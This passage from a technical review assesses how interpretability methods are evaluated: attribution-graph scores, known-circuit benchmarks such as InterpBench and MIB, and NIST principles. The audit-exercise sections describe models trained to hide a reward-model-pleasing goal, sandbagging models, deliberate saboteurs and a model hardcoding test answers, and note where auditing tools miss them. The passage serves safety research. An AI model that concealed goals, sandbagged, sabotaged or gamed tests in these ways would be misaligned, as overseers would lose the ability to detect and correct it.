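replacement = influence of the prompt's tokens ÷ influence of the tokens and error nodes together

If a chain of three links runs from the prompt to the output, and 20% of the input at each link comes from an error node, completeness is 80%. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, because it includes only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

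Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one prompt with two kinds of transcoder:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the reported scores. A provider could describe the second graph as 78% complete even though an analyst can trace only 37% of the influence back to the prompt.

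### What the graph scores leave out

Dropping the signs can hide how much an error node matters. Suppose a node receives +5 from one feature, −5 from another and +1 from an error node. The features cancel out, so the error node supplies the entire net input. But in absolute values, the features account for 10 of the 11 units of input, so the node counts as 91% explained.

The scores also don't account for anything the method leaves out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to the text after "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. The graph has no error node for this omission, so the omission does not lower either score.

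Published diagrams are simpler than the graphs behind them. One such graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87 after light pruning, 55 nodes and 0.70 at the default setting, and 27 nodes and 0.58 after heavier pruning. Researchers then select the most interesting parts and group similar features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these final diagrams because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull.

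In their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves rather than applying a threshold to either score. Failures may also be concentrated where an auditor most needs an answer. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

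Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by intervening in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. These results are better evidence than either score that the graphs reflect real mechanisms, at least over short distances.

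### Later changes to the scores

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and several laboratories then reproduced many of the original findings. In a joint account of this work, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. They also tried fine-tuning a transcoder to make the model containing it behave more like the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Tuning a transcoder for one measure could therefore worsen the other.

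Researchers can now also score the simplified diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of both scores on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. These versions count only the features an analyst has placed in a named group. They are more useful to a reader because an active feature explains little if nobody has interpreted it.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on the average signal over a whole message, which keeps the graphs small for long conversations. The autoencoder's relative error was 0.097 on these averages but 1.799 on individual tokens, worse than the error of 1 that a reconstruction of all zeros would give. A completeness score for such a graph applies only to the averages, so an auditor could not use it to assess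 a decision that depended on one word.

### Which uses need completeness

The main defence of these tools is that researchers can use them to find hypotheses, then test them in other ways. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare this to biology, where careful observation suggests ideas for later experiments. If a graph suggests that a model plans a rhyme in advance, researchers can change the planned word inside the model and see whether the line changes. If it does, the experiment supports the finding even if the dictionary missed thousands of other features. Audit teams have similarly used autoencoders to look for leads about a hidden behaviour.

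Monitoring and steering do not need a complete dictionary either. A company that wants to detect requests for malware needs one or a few features with known miss and false-alarm rates on realistic traffic. It can measure those rates directly and should compare them with a simple classifier's, as AxBench did.

A claim about the *main* reason for an output requires a more complete graph. With a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the influence comes from error nodes, which could contain a larger factor than any the graph identifies. Removing dangerous knowledge requires even greater completeness, because the model may be able to recover the knowledge from a single feature that the dictionary missed.

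Completeness matters most for claims of absence, such as a report that a dictionary contains no feature for deception. The experiments on artificial data give reason to doubt such a report, since autoencoders mostly missed the rare features, and a model might deceive people only rarely. A loss-recovered score of 95% does not address that doubt. The auditor needs a known-answer test to measure how often the method finds a rare mechanism that is present.

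## Benchmarks built on models whose mechanism is known

To measure how often a method misses a mechanism, researchers need models whose mechanism they already know. They can write a model's weights directly from a program, or train a network to follow a design they have chosen. Either way, they can check the results of circuit-finding methods against the known mechanism, but these models are much smaller and simpler than the ones people use.

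### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that processes each position in a text separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

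Their main example is the program for the proportion of "x" characters, which Miller and colleagues later used to compare replacement values:

1. Mark each character 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first line into an MLP layer and the other two into a single attention head. The compiled model also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because the architecture alternates between the two types. The circuit is therefore one MLP layer and one head. Miller and colleagues showed that even in this case, whether a connection that carries only position belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain.

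Compiled models are unusually easy to read because most of their weights are zero and each variable in the program has its own place in the signal. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover a program from the compiled model's weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals.

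Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the signal into fewer dimensions. A compressed model for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs differed noticeably from those of the original compiled model (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). It had apparently learned to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the original used a separate slot for every possible position. Compression therefore made the program an inexact description of the model, so the program could only partly serve as the known correct answer for testing interpretability methods.

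### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 86 small, ordinary-looking transformers trained to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 follow circuits compiled by Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

For the "x" program, they assign the marks to one MLP layer and the averaging to one attention head. Training then combines three tests:

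- *Swap an assigned part.* Run the program on "xacx", but replace its marks with those from "axxx". The output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Make the same swap in the network's assigned MLP layer, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
- *Swap an unassigned part.* Replace the output of some other component with its output on "axxx". Penalise the network if it no longer gives the right answer for "xacx".
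- *Change nothing.* Penalise the network for wrong answers in normal use.

Networks trained with an earlier method, which lacked the second test, often did part of the computation in components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed both kinds of swap test on every validation example.

The resulting answer key still has weaknesses. Training for these 16 models swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so two unassigned components could have learned to compensate for each other. For later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped random groups of unassigned components together to discourage this. Swaps also cannot detect a component that contributes the same amount on every input. When Gupta and colleagues replaced signals with zeros (zero ablation), some components outside the circuits had large effects. They acknowledge that the circuits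 may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced every signal outside each circuit with an average. On a scale from 0 to 1, none of the "x" model's outputs came within 0.05 of the right answer, and 84.1% came within 0.25. The models that sort inputs into categories did better, with accuracies from 63% to 100%. Either the answer key for the "x" model is incomplete or a correct circuit can fail a common faithfulness test. Gupta and colleagues favour the second explanation, because replacing so many signals at once can put a model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

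### Marking a method against the key

Suppose the "x" model has two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of ten components. Two of these are in the circuit. A method ranks all ten by importance and reports the top three, which are the correct MLP and two heads outside the circuit.

| | In the circuit | Outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1 (true positive) | 2 (false positives) |
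| Not reported | 1 (false negative) | 6 (true negatives) |

The true positive rate is 1/2 and the false positive rate is 2/8. Both depend on the choice to report three components, so researchers often use the AUROC, which covers every possible cut-off. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen part of the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen part outside it. If the correct MLP layer ranked first and the correct head ranked fourth, the circuit's parts would rank higher in 8 + 6 of the 16 possible comparisons, giving an AUROC of 0.875. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

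A method with a high AUROC can still report mostly incorrect connections. If a circuit contains 100 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a method with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would report 90 correct connections and about 324 incorrect ones. An auditor searching for a hidden mechanism might accept that many false positives to keep false negatives low, but a company describing its model in a technical file should not. A standard would need to limit false positives and false negatives separately.

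Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC on connections. ACDC did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as EAP-IG. Plain EAP did worst. Earlier tests, which relied partly on circuits researchers had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and one of the three methods it outperformed here.

The key covers whole attention heads but not the parts inside them, because training fixed only the role of each head as a whole. Gupta and colleagues therefore had to count a head as found if a method selected any part of it. The key also shows only where the mechanism is, so a method could match the key and still describe a head's function incorrectly.

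### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that uses models not designed for testing: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The four main tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

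One track covers circuits. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, measured in logits. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

*f*(*C*) = [ *m*(*C*) − *m*(nothing) ] ÷ [ *m*(full model) − *m*(nothing) ]

where "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. Mueller and colleagues measure *f* for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and plot it against size. They summarise the curve with the two scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues later criticised: CPR, the area under it (higher is better), and CMD, the area between it and the line *f* = 1 (lower is better).

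Random circuits score about 0.25 on CPR because of how the circuit sizes are spaced. They recover almost nothing with 50% of the connections and everything with 100%, and the area under the straight line between those two points is 0.25. One method scored 3.20 on the indirect object task in Gemma, so its circuits exaggerated the model's preference about threefold on average.

A version of EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Several other methods came close, including one that learns which connections to keep. Methods that select whole components instead of connections generally did worse, partly because selecting a component also includes many connections.

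### What the second track found about sparse autoencoders

The other track tests methods for locating a *causal variable*, an intermediate quantity in an algorithm the model may be using. For example, the school method for adding 17 and 25 has a carried one. The researcher takes the signals thought to represent the carry and replaces their values with those from the model's run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the signals do represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

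Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing these signals. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the signal, using the hypothesised algorithm as a guide. The other methods choose from a fixed set, such as sparse autoencoder features or "neurons", which here means the individual numbers in the signal. This selection of results gives the percentage averaged over layers:

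| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (easy ARC questions) | Gemma | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Letter of the right answer (easy ARC questions) | Gemma | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Country of a city | Gemma | 57 | 53 | 49 |
| Carried one | Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 |

Neurons had a higher average than autoencoder features in every comparison, although the features were about a point ahead in a few cases when only the best layer is counted. As with AxBench, this is evidence against autoencoders only as a way to find a concept that someone has already named.

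DAS first appeared to find the carried one in the middle layers of Llama, but it failed when Mueller and colleagues used random pairs of sums. They concluded that it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the earlier pairs. Without a known mechanism to check against, researchers cannot tell whether DAS missed the carry or Llama does not use one. The second explanation is plausible because the pathways that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku did not follow the addition method taught in school.

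### Which scores have a true answer key

Only a small part of MIB compares a method's answer with a known mechanism:

| Part of the benchmark | What the score compares | Known mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit in one InterpBench-style model | The method's ranking with the built-in circuit | Yes |
| Circuits in the four ordinary models | The circuit's output with the full model's | No |
| Causal variables | The model's output after a swap with a hypothesised algorithm's | No |

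The InterpBench-style model has six layers and performs the indirect object task. Some methods rank very differently on it than on the same task in GPT-2 small:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
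| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching measures the effect of replacing each connection, while EAP only estimates it. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit's connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. They also suggest that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

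The disagreement could mean that a good CMD does not indicate the right circuit, or that methods behave differently on the two models. Also calculating CMD on the known-circuit model would help separate these explanations. We should be cautious about a column based on one model, especially since random rankings averaged 0.44 over three tries instead of the expected 0.5.

### The leaderboard and later work

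A public competition in 2025 used MIB to compare new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for circuits and one team entered two for causal variables. Combining several existing methods gave the best CPR, and filtering out connections with unstable effects gave especially strong CMD scores, but there was no overall winner. None of the new circuit methods has a reported score on the known-circuit model, so the reported gains are all in faithfulness.

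The new methods for finding causal variables raised the average score for one variable in Llama, the country of a city, from 58% to 70%. They transform the signal in more flexible, non-linear ways, and Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can learn the variable itself and then appear to find it in a model that does not use it. Running the same method on a network known to lack the variable would be a useful control.

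Arad and colleagues left the leaderboard open, but MIB has not become a common standard. Seth and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that methods and evaluation criteria were still scattered across incompatible code repositories. Researchers also still use the older artificial models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses compiled RASP programs and describes the InterpBench models only as "claimed to be more realistic". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench to test whether an AI agent can explain what each component does, using the original program as the answer key. Such a key is still available only for models built from programs.

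### Whether the results transfer to ordinary models

A method that finds a circuit in one of these models may fail on a frontier model. Each InterpBench model performs one simple task, while a language model performs many with the same components. Circuits in language models also often just shift the probabilities of words instead of giving definite answers as RASP programs do. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench because its models have too few features for a meaningful result.

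The usual reply is that an easy test can still rule methods out, even if passing it proves little. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in a small, clean model will not give faithful results on a large one. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

This is mostly right, but a method can also fail because of a quirk in the artificial model. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and suggest this as a reason plain EAP did badly. Plain EAP later did well on faithfulness in several of MIB's ordinary models. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might depend on properties that only real models have. A certifier should therefore reject a method only if it fails on several known-circuit models made in different ways.

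There is some direct evidence that InterpBench models are more realistic than compiled ones. For the "x" task, the weights of the InterpBench model were distributed much more like those of a normally trained network than the compiled model's were. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC rejected, at a range of thresholds, and recorded how accuracy changed. Across five tasks, the results for InterpBench models correlated at 0.80 with those for normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. But the normally trained models were small networks that had learned the same simple tasks, so these results provide little evidence about language models.

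Some weaknesses appear in both settings. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores misranked altered circuits on all ten InterpBench models they tested and on all four tasks in ordinary models. Accuracy may also fall as models become more realistic. In all but five tasks, ACDC ranked connections at least as well on the compiled models as on the more realistic InterpBench versions. Error rates from either kind of model therefore probably underestimate those on a frontier model, and nobody can yet calculate by how much.

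Gupta and colleagues suggest building larger models that each contain many known circuits. Researchers could then measure how error rates change with size and complexity. They can instead plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model, which makes the test more realistic but leaves the exact mechanism unknown.

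## Audit exercises on models with a planted behaviour

To plant a behaviour in a language model, researchers train it on examples of the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is. The answer key is a sentence such as "the model flatters every user" instead of a list of components, so an audit exercise can't show whether an explanation is faithful. It measures whether a tool helps an auditor reach the right finding:

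added value = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

A faithful explanation may add nothing to an audit, for example if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model a few questions. A tool that is often wrong can still be useful if the auditor checks its leads.

### A hidden goal with 52 symptoms

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential exercise of this kind in 2025. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the model and describe how Marks's team planted the goal in it. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores the chat model's answers. The planted goal was to do whatever reward models score highly, even where the scores are mistaken.

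The team planted the hidden goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why it did so. To succeed, an auditor had to find the goal that connected these behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as the preference for chocolate.

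*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted behaviour. It is less clear how much the interpretability tools helped. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools which worked in its earlier experiments helped auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. In one later experiment, AI agents replaced the human teams. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, which included invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data. That would be little help with a real model whose bad behaviour did not come from any particular documents.

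They repeated the exercise with an AI auditor and a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an internal signal in words and another tries to rebuild the signal from the description. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the goal in 12–15% of attempts with this tool and in less than 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help.

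The tool therefore raised the auditor's success rate by roughly ten percentage points, though the auditor still missed the goal at least 85% of the time. The result also depends on what counts as finding the goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier marking scheme because it gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, the kind their tool provides. They adjusted the scheme until it matched their own marks on 22 reports, then used it unchanged to mark every run. The change seems reasonable, but an independent referee should make such decisions if the score will support a certificate.

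### AuditBench

Success in auditing one model may not carry over to others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions of each behaviour by planting it through either example conversations or descriptive documents, then training the model more lightly or more strongly against admitting it.

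The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. The agent ended each attempt by submitting ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. In each configuration, the agent made 16 attempts on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896.

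| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three simple prompting tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

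Five of the tools read or alter the model's internal signals. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model:

| Planted with | Training against admitting it | Average change from chat only (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Lighter | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

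The four groups are the same size, so the average effect across all 56 models is close to zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of the harm. The other four internal tools added about three points on average, compared with 22.5 points for the best prompting tool.

An evaluation that compared an interpretability tool only with ordinary chat could therefore credit the tool with findings that better questions would also have produced. AxBench reported a similar result for sparse autoencoders. Prompting did not solve the hardest cases either. When the behaviour was planted using conversations and the stronger training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

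### Good evidence that does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a tool succeeded on a model if at least 10% of the tool's outputs were strong evidence of the planted behaviour. These tests use far fewer resources than full audits, but tools that did well on them did not always help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

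When the agent had a tool that let the model continue a piece of raw text, it didn't use the tool in two-thirds of its attempts. Other tools distracted it. Honesty steering, for example, often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The agent also missed good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

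A success rate therefore depends on the tool, the auditor and how the output is presented. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same features, or might ask such good questions that it no longer needed them. Evaluators would have to remeasure both success rates whenever they changed the auditor.

The sparse autoencoder's one clear success was on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where it raised the agent's score from 1 in 16 attempts to 8. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals, reached 14, and two of the prompting tools reached 15. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model was one of 12 that the researchers set aside and used to develop their tools. The published results include behaviours from that group. A certifier should test tools on models that the toolmaker has never seen.

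### Counting false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor accuses a clean model. Allowing ten guesses makes this a bigger problem. An agent that ignored the model and always submitted the same ten common faults would succeed 29% of the time if the list covered four of the 14 behaviours. Subtracting the chat-only rate corrects for some of these lucky successes, but one correct guess still counts as a success even if the other nine are false accusations. The original Llama model may also have had faults of its own, so an agent could report a real problem and receive no credit.

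Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their partners included clean models in an exercise on *sandbagging*, which means concealing an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how one team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. The benign models could have odd but harmless habits. A second team then had 160 person-hours to tell the five apart, without training them. It classified only one correctly:

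| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 1 | 1 |
| Benign | 3 | 0 |

The team caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. Flagging all five would have caught both sandbagging models with the same number of false alarms. If the exercise had included only the sandbagging models, it would not have measured false alarms, and the team's result might have looked like a partial success. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

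The team also used probes, simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal signals. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but the benign models' harmless habits set off false alarms. Taylor and colleagues conclude that one audit team and ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

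The rules for winning are nevertheless a useful design, because a team could not win by accusing every model or by being right for reasons that nobody else could follow. The auditors had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

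An Anthropic exercise had a better result on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and included two benign models. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five within two hours. The audit examined the models' behaviour in simulated conversations, so it provides little evidence about interpretability tools.

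The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of them hid this evidence. The benign models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues report that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of benign models can therefore determine whether a method passes, and unusually well-behaved ones would make the task too easy.

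### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Success rates also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this with three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that the resulting versions showed the behaviour about equally often. Otherwise a tool might do better on one version just because the behaviour was more common. AuditBench does not control for how often the behaviour appears.

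The tools' scores still varied widely between versions. The order of the training data made little difference in the one family tested, so random variation in training probably does not explain the differences in scores. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret, because the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model.

Szablewski and colleagues also planted the behaviour in two more realistic ways, which usually produced models that were harder to interpret. They either put the behaviour into part of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, or trained a new model on the answers of one that already had it. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time on models trained on another model's answers. A benchmark that used only direct training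 would have given a success rate two and a half times as high. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the behaviour, which auditors of a real model may not have.

More realistic models are not always harder to interpret, though. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that a test model should keep its original knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and internal signals should look natural. The 80 models they examined from an earlier collection had kept, on average, 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them with a different method restored much of what they had lost.

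The models whose knowledge and conversation improved most also tended to become easier to read with the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate signals into the words they would predict. This correlation doesn't prove that the damage had been hiding the behaviour. But it suggests that crude training can make a tool look worse as well as better, so we can't correct for the artificiality of planted behaviours by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

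Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many behaviours and several training methods, with the strength of the behaviour matched. A certifier could do this and report both the average and the lowest score. Even the lowest score would apply only to the training methods included, and faults that nobody planted might arise differently.

### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on unexpected behaviours they found in ordinary models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

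The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. An AI auditor saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the chance that the change would affect the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the change had shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the shift was 15 points or less. The auditor worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

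None of the tools improved the auditor's predictions. The result was similar with auditors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because they bring unexpected concepts into the model's internal signals. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know how it led to the output. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

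This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes the auditor's task as well as the origin of the behaviour. In most audit exercises, the auditor has to discover a hidden behaviour, whereas here the auditor could already see the behaviour and had to judge a suggested cause. A tool might be good for raising suspicions but poor for testing them. Giving the same prediction task to auditors of models with planted behaviours would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

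Karvonen and colleagues also looked at whether tools are better at suggesting causes by reviewing four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved the original researchers time, but four cases chosen for publication can't show how often it finds something that an auditor would otherwise miss.

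The test covers only behaviours whose causes researchers can confirm by changing the prompt, a limit that is hard to avoid. An auditor could confirm those causes the same way, without the tool. Interpretability tools would be most valuable for questions that can't be checked like this, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Failing the test is evidence that a tool won't work on these harder questions, but passing it would still leave doubt about whether the tool does.

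### Keeping the test secret

An auditor that has learned to look for out-of-place concepts could do well on planted behaviours without getting better at finding natural ones. Publishing a benchmark makes this specialisation easier. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and list of behaviours so that other researchers could use them, but future AI auditors may therefore be trained on the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor partly because it lacked information about the 2025 exercise. Human auditors have the same problem, since a team can't repeat an exercise after learning the answer.

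A certifier would therefore need a supply of unpublished models, including clean ones, and would have to replace them as auditors learned what they contained. The replacements would need to be about as difficult to audit as the originals, or a change in the success rate could reflect the new models instead of the tool. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in difficulty.

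## NIST: principles for explainable AI without a test method

A national measurement institute could supply unpublished test models and agreed test methods. In the United States, that institute is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST has worked on explainable AI since about 2020 and has published principles, definitions, a risk framework and a list of metrics, but none of them sets a test that an explanation must pass.

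### The four principles

When NIST released a draft of its principles in 2020, it described the document as "intended to stimulate a conversation". A public workshop followed in January 2021, and the final version came out that September. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that explainable systems should follow four principles:

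- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

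Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. If a user gives it a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird instead of guessing a species. If the program labels a photograph "cardinal" and gives the red crest as its reason, it satisfies the first two principles, because it gives a reason that a birdwatcher can understand. But if it relied on the bird feeder in the background instead, the reason is false, and only the principle of explanation accuracy rules it out.

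Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues link it to research that uses the terms "fidelity" and "faithfulness". They distinguish it from decision accuracy because a program can identify a bird correctly but misreport how it did so. The explanation accuracy principle also covers part of completeness. Phillips and colleagues note that the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" might not count as highly accurate because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning. Nothing in the alert is false, so its only fault is the omission. They accept this omission because people need to act quickly.

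An explanation can meet the principle by reflecting only the system's process, which Phillips and colleagues define to include documentation and information about the training data. Under a literal reading, an accurate data sheet about a lender's model would qualify, although a rejected applicant could not learn from it why the lender refused the loan.

### How NIST's authors would measure accuracy

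Phillips and colleagues observe that AI researchers have standard measures of decision accuracy but are still developing them for explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues survey the attempts but do not recommend one or give a threshold for any. Some researchers build a simple model that imitates the complicated one and count how often the two agree. Some ask people to check whether explanations make sense. Others change the input or the model and measure the effect. Examples include the infidelity measure, the remove-and-retrain test and the randomisation checks on saliency maps.

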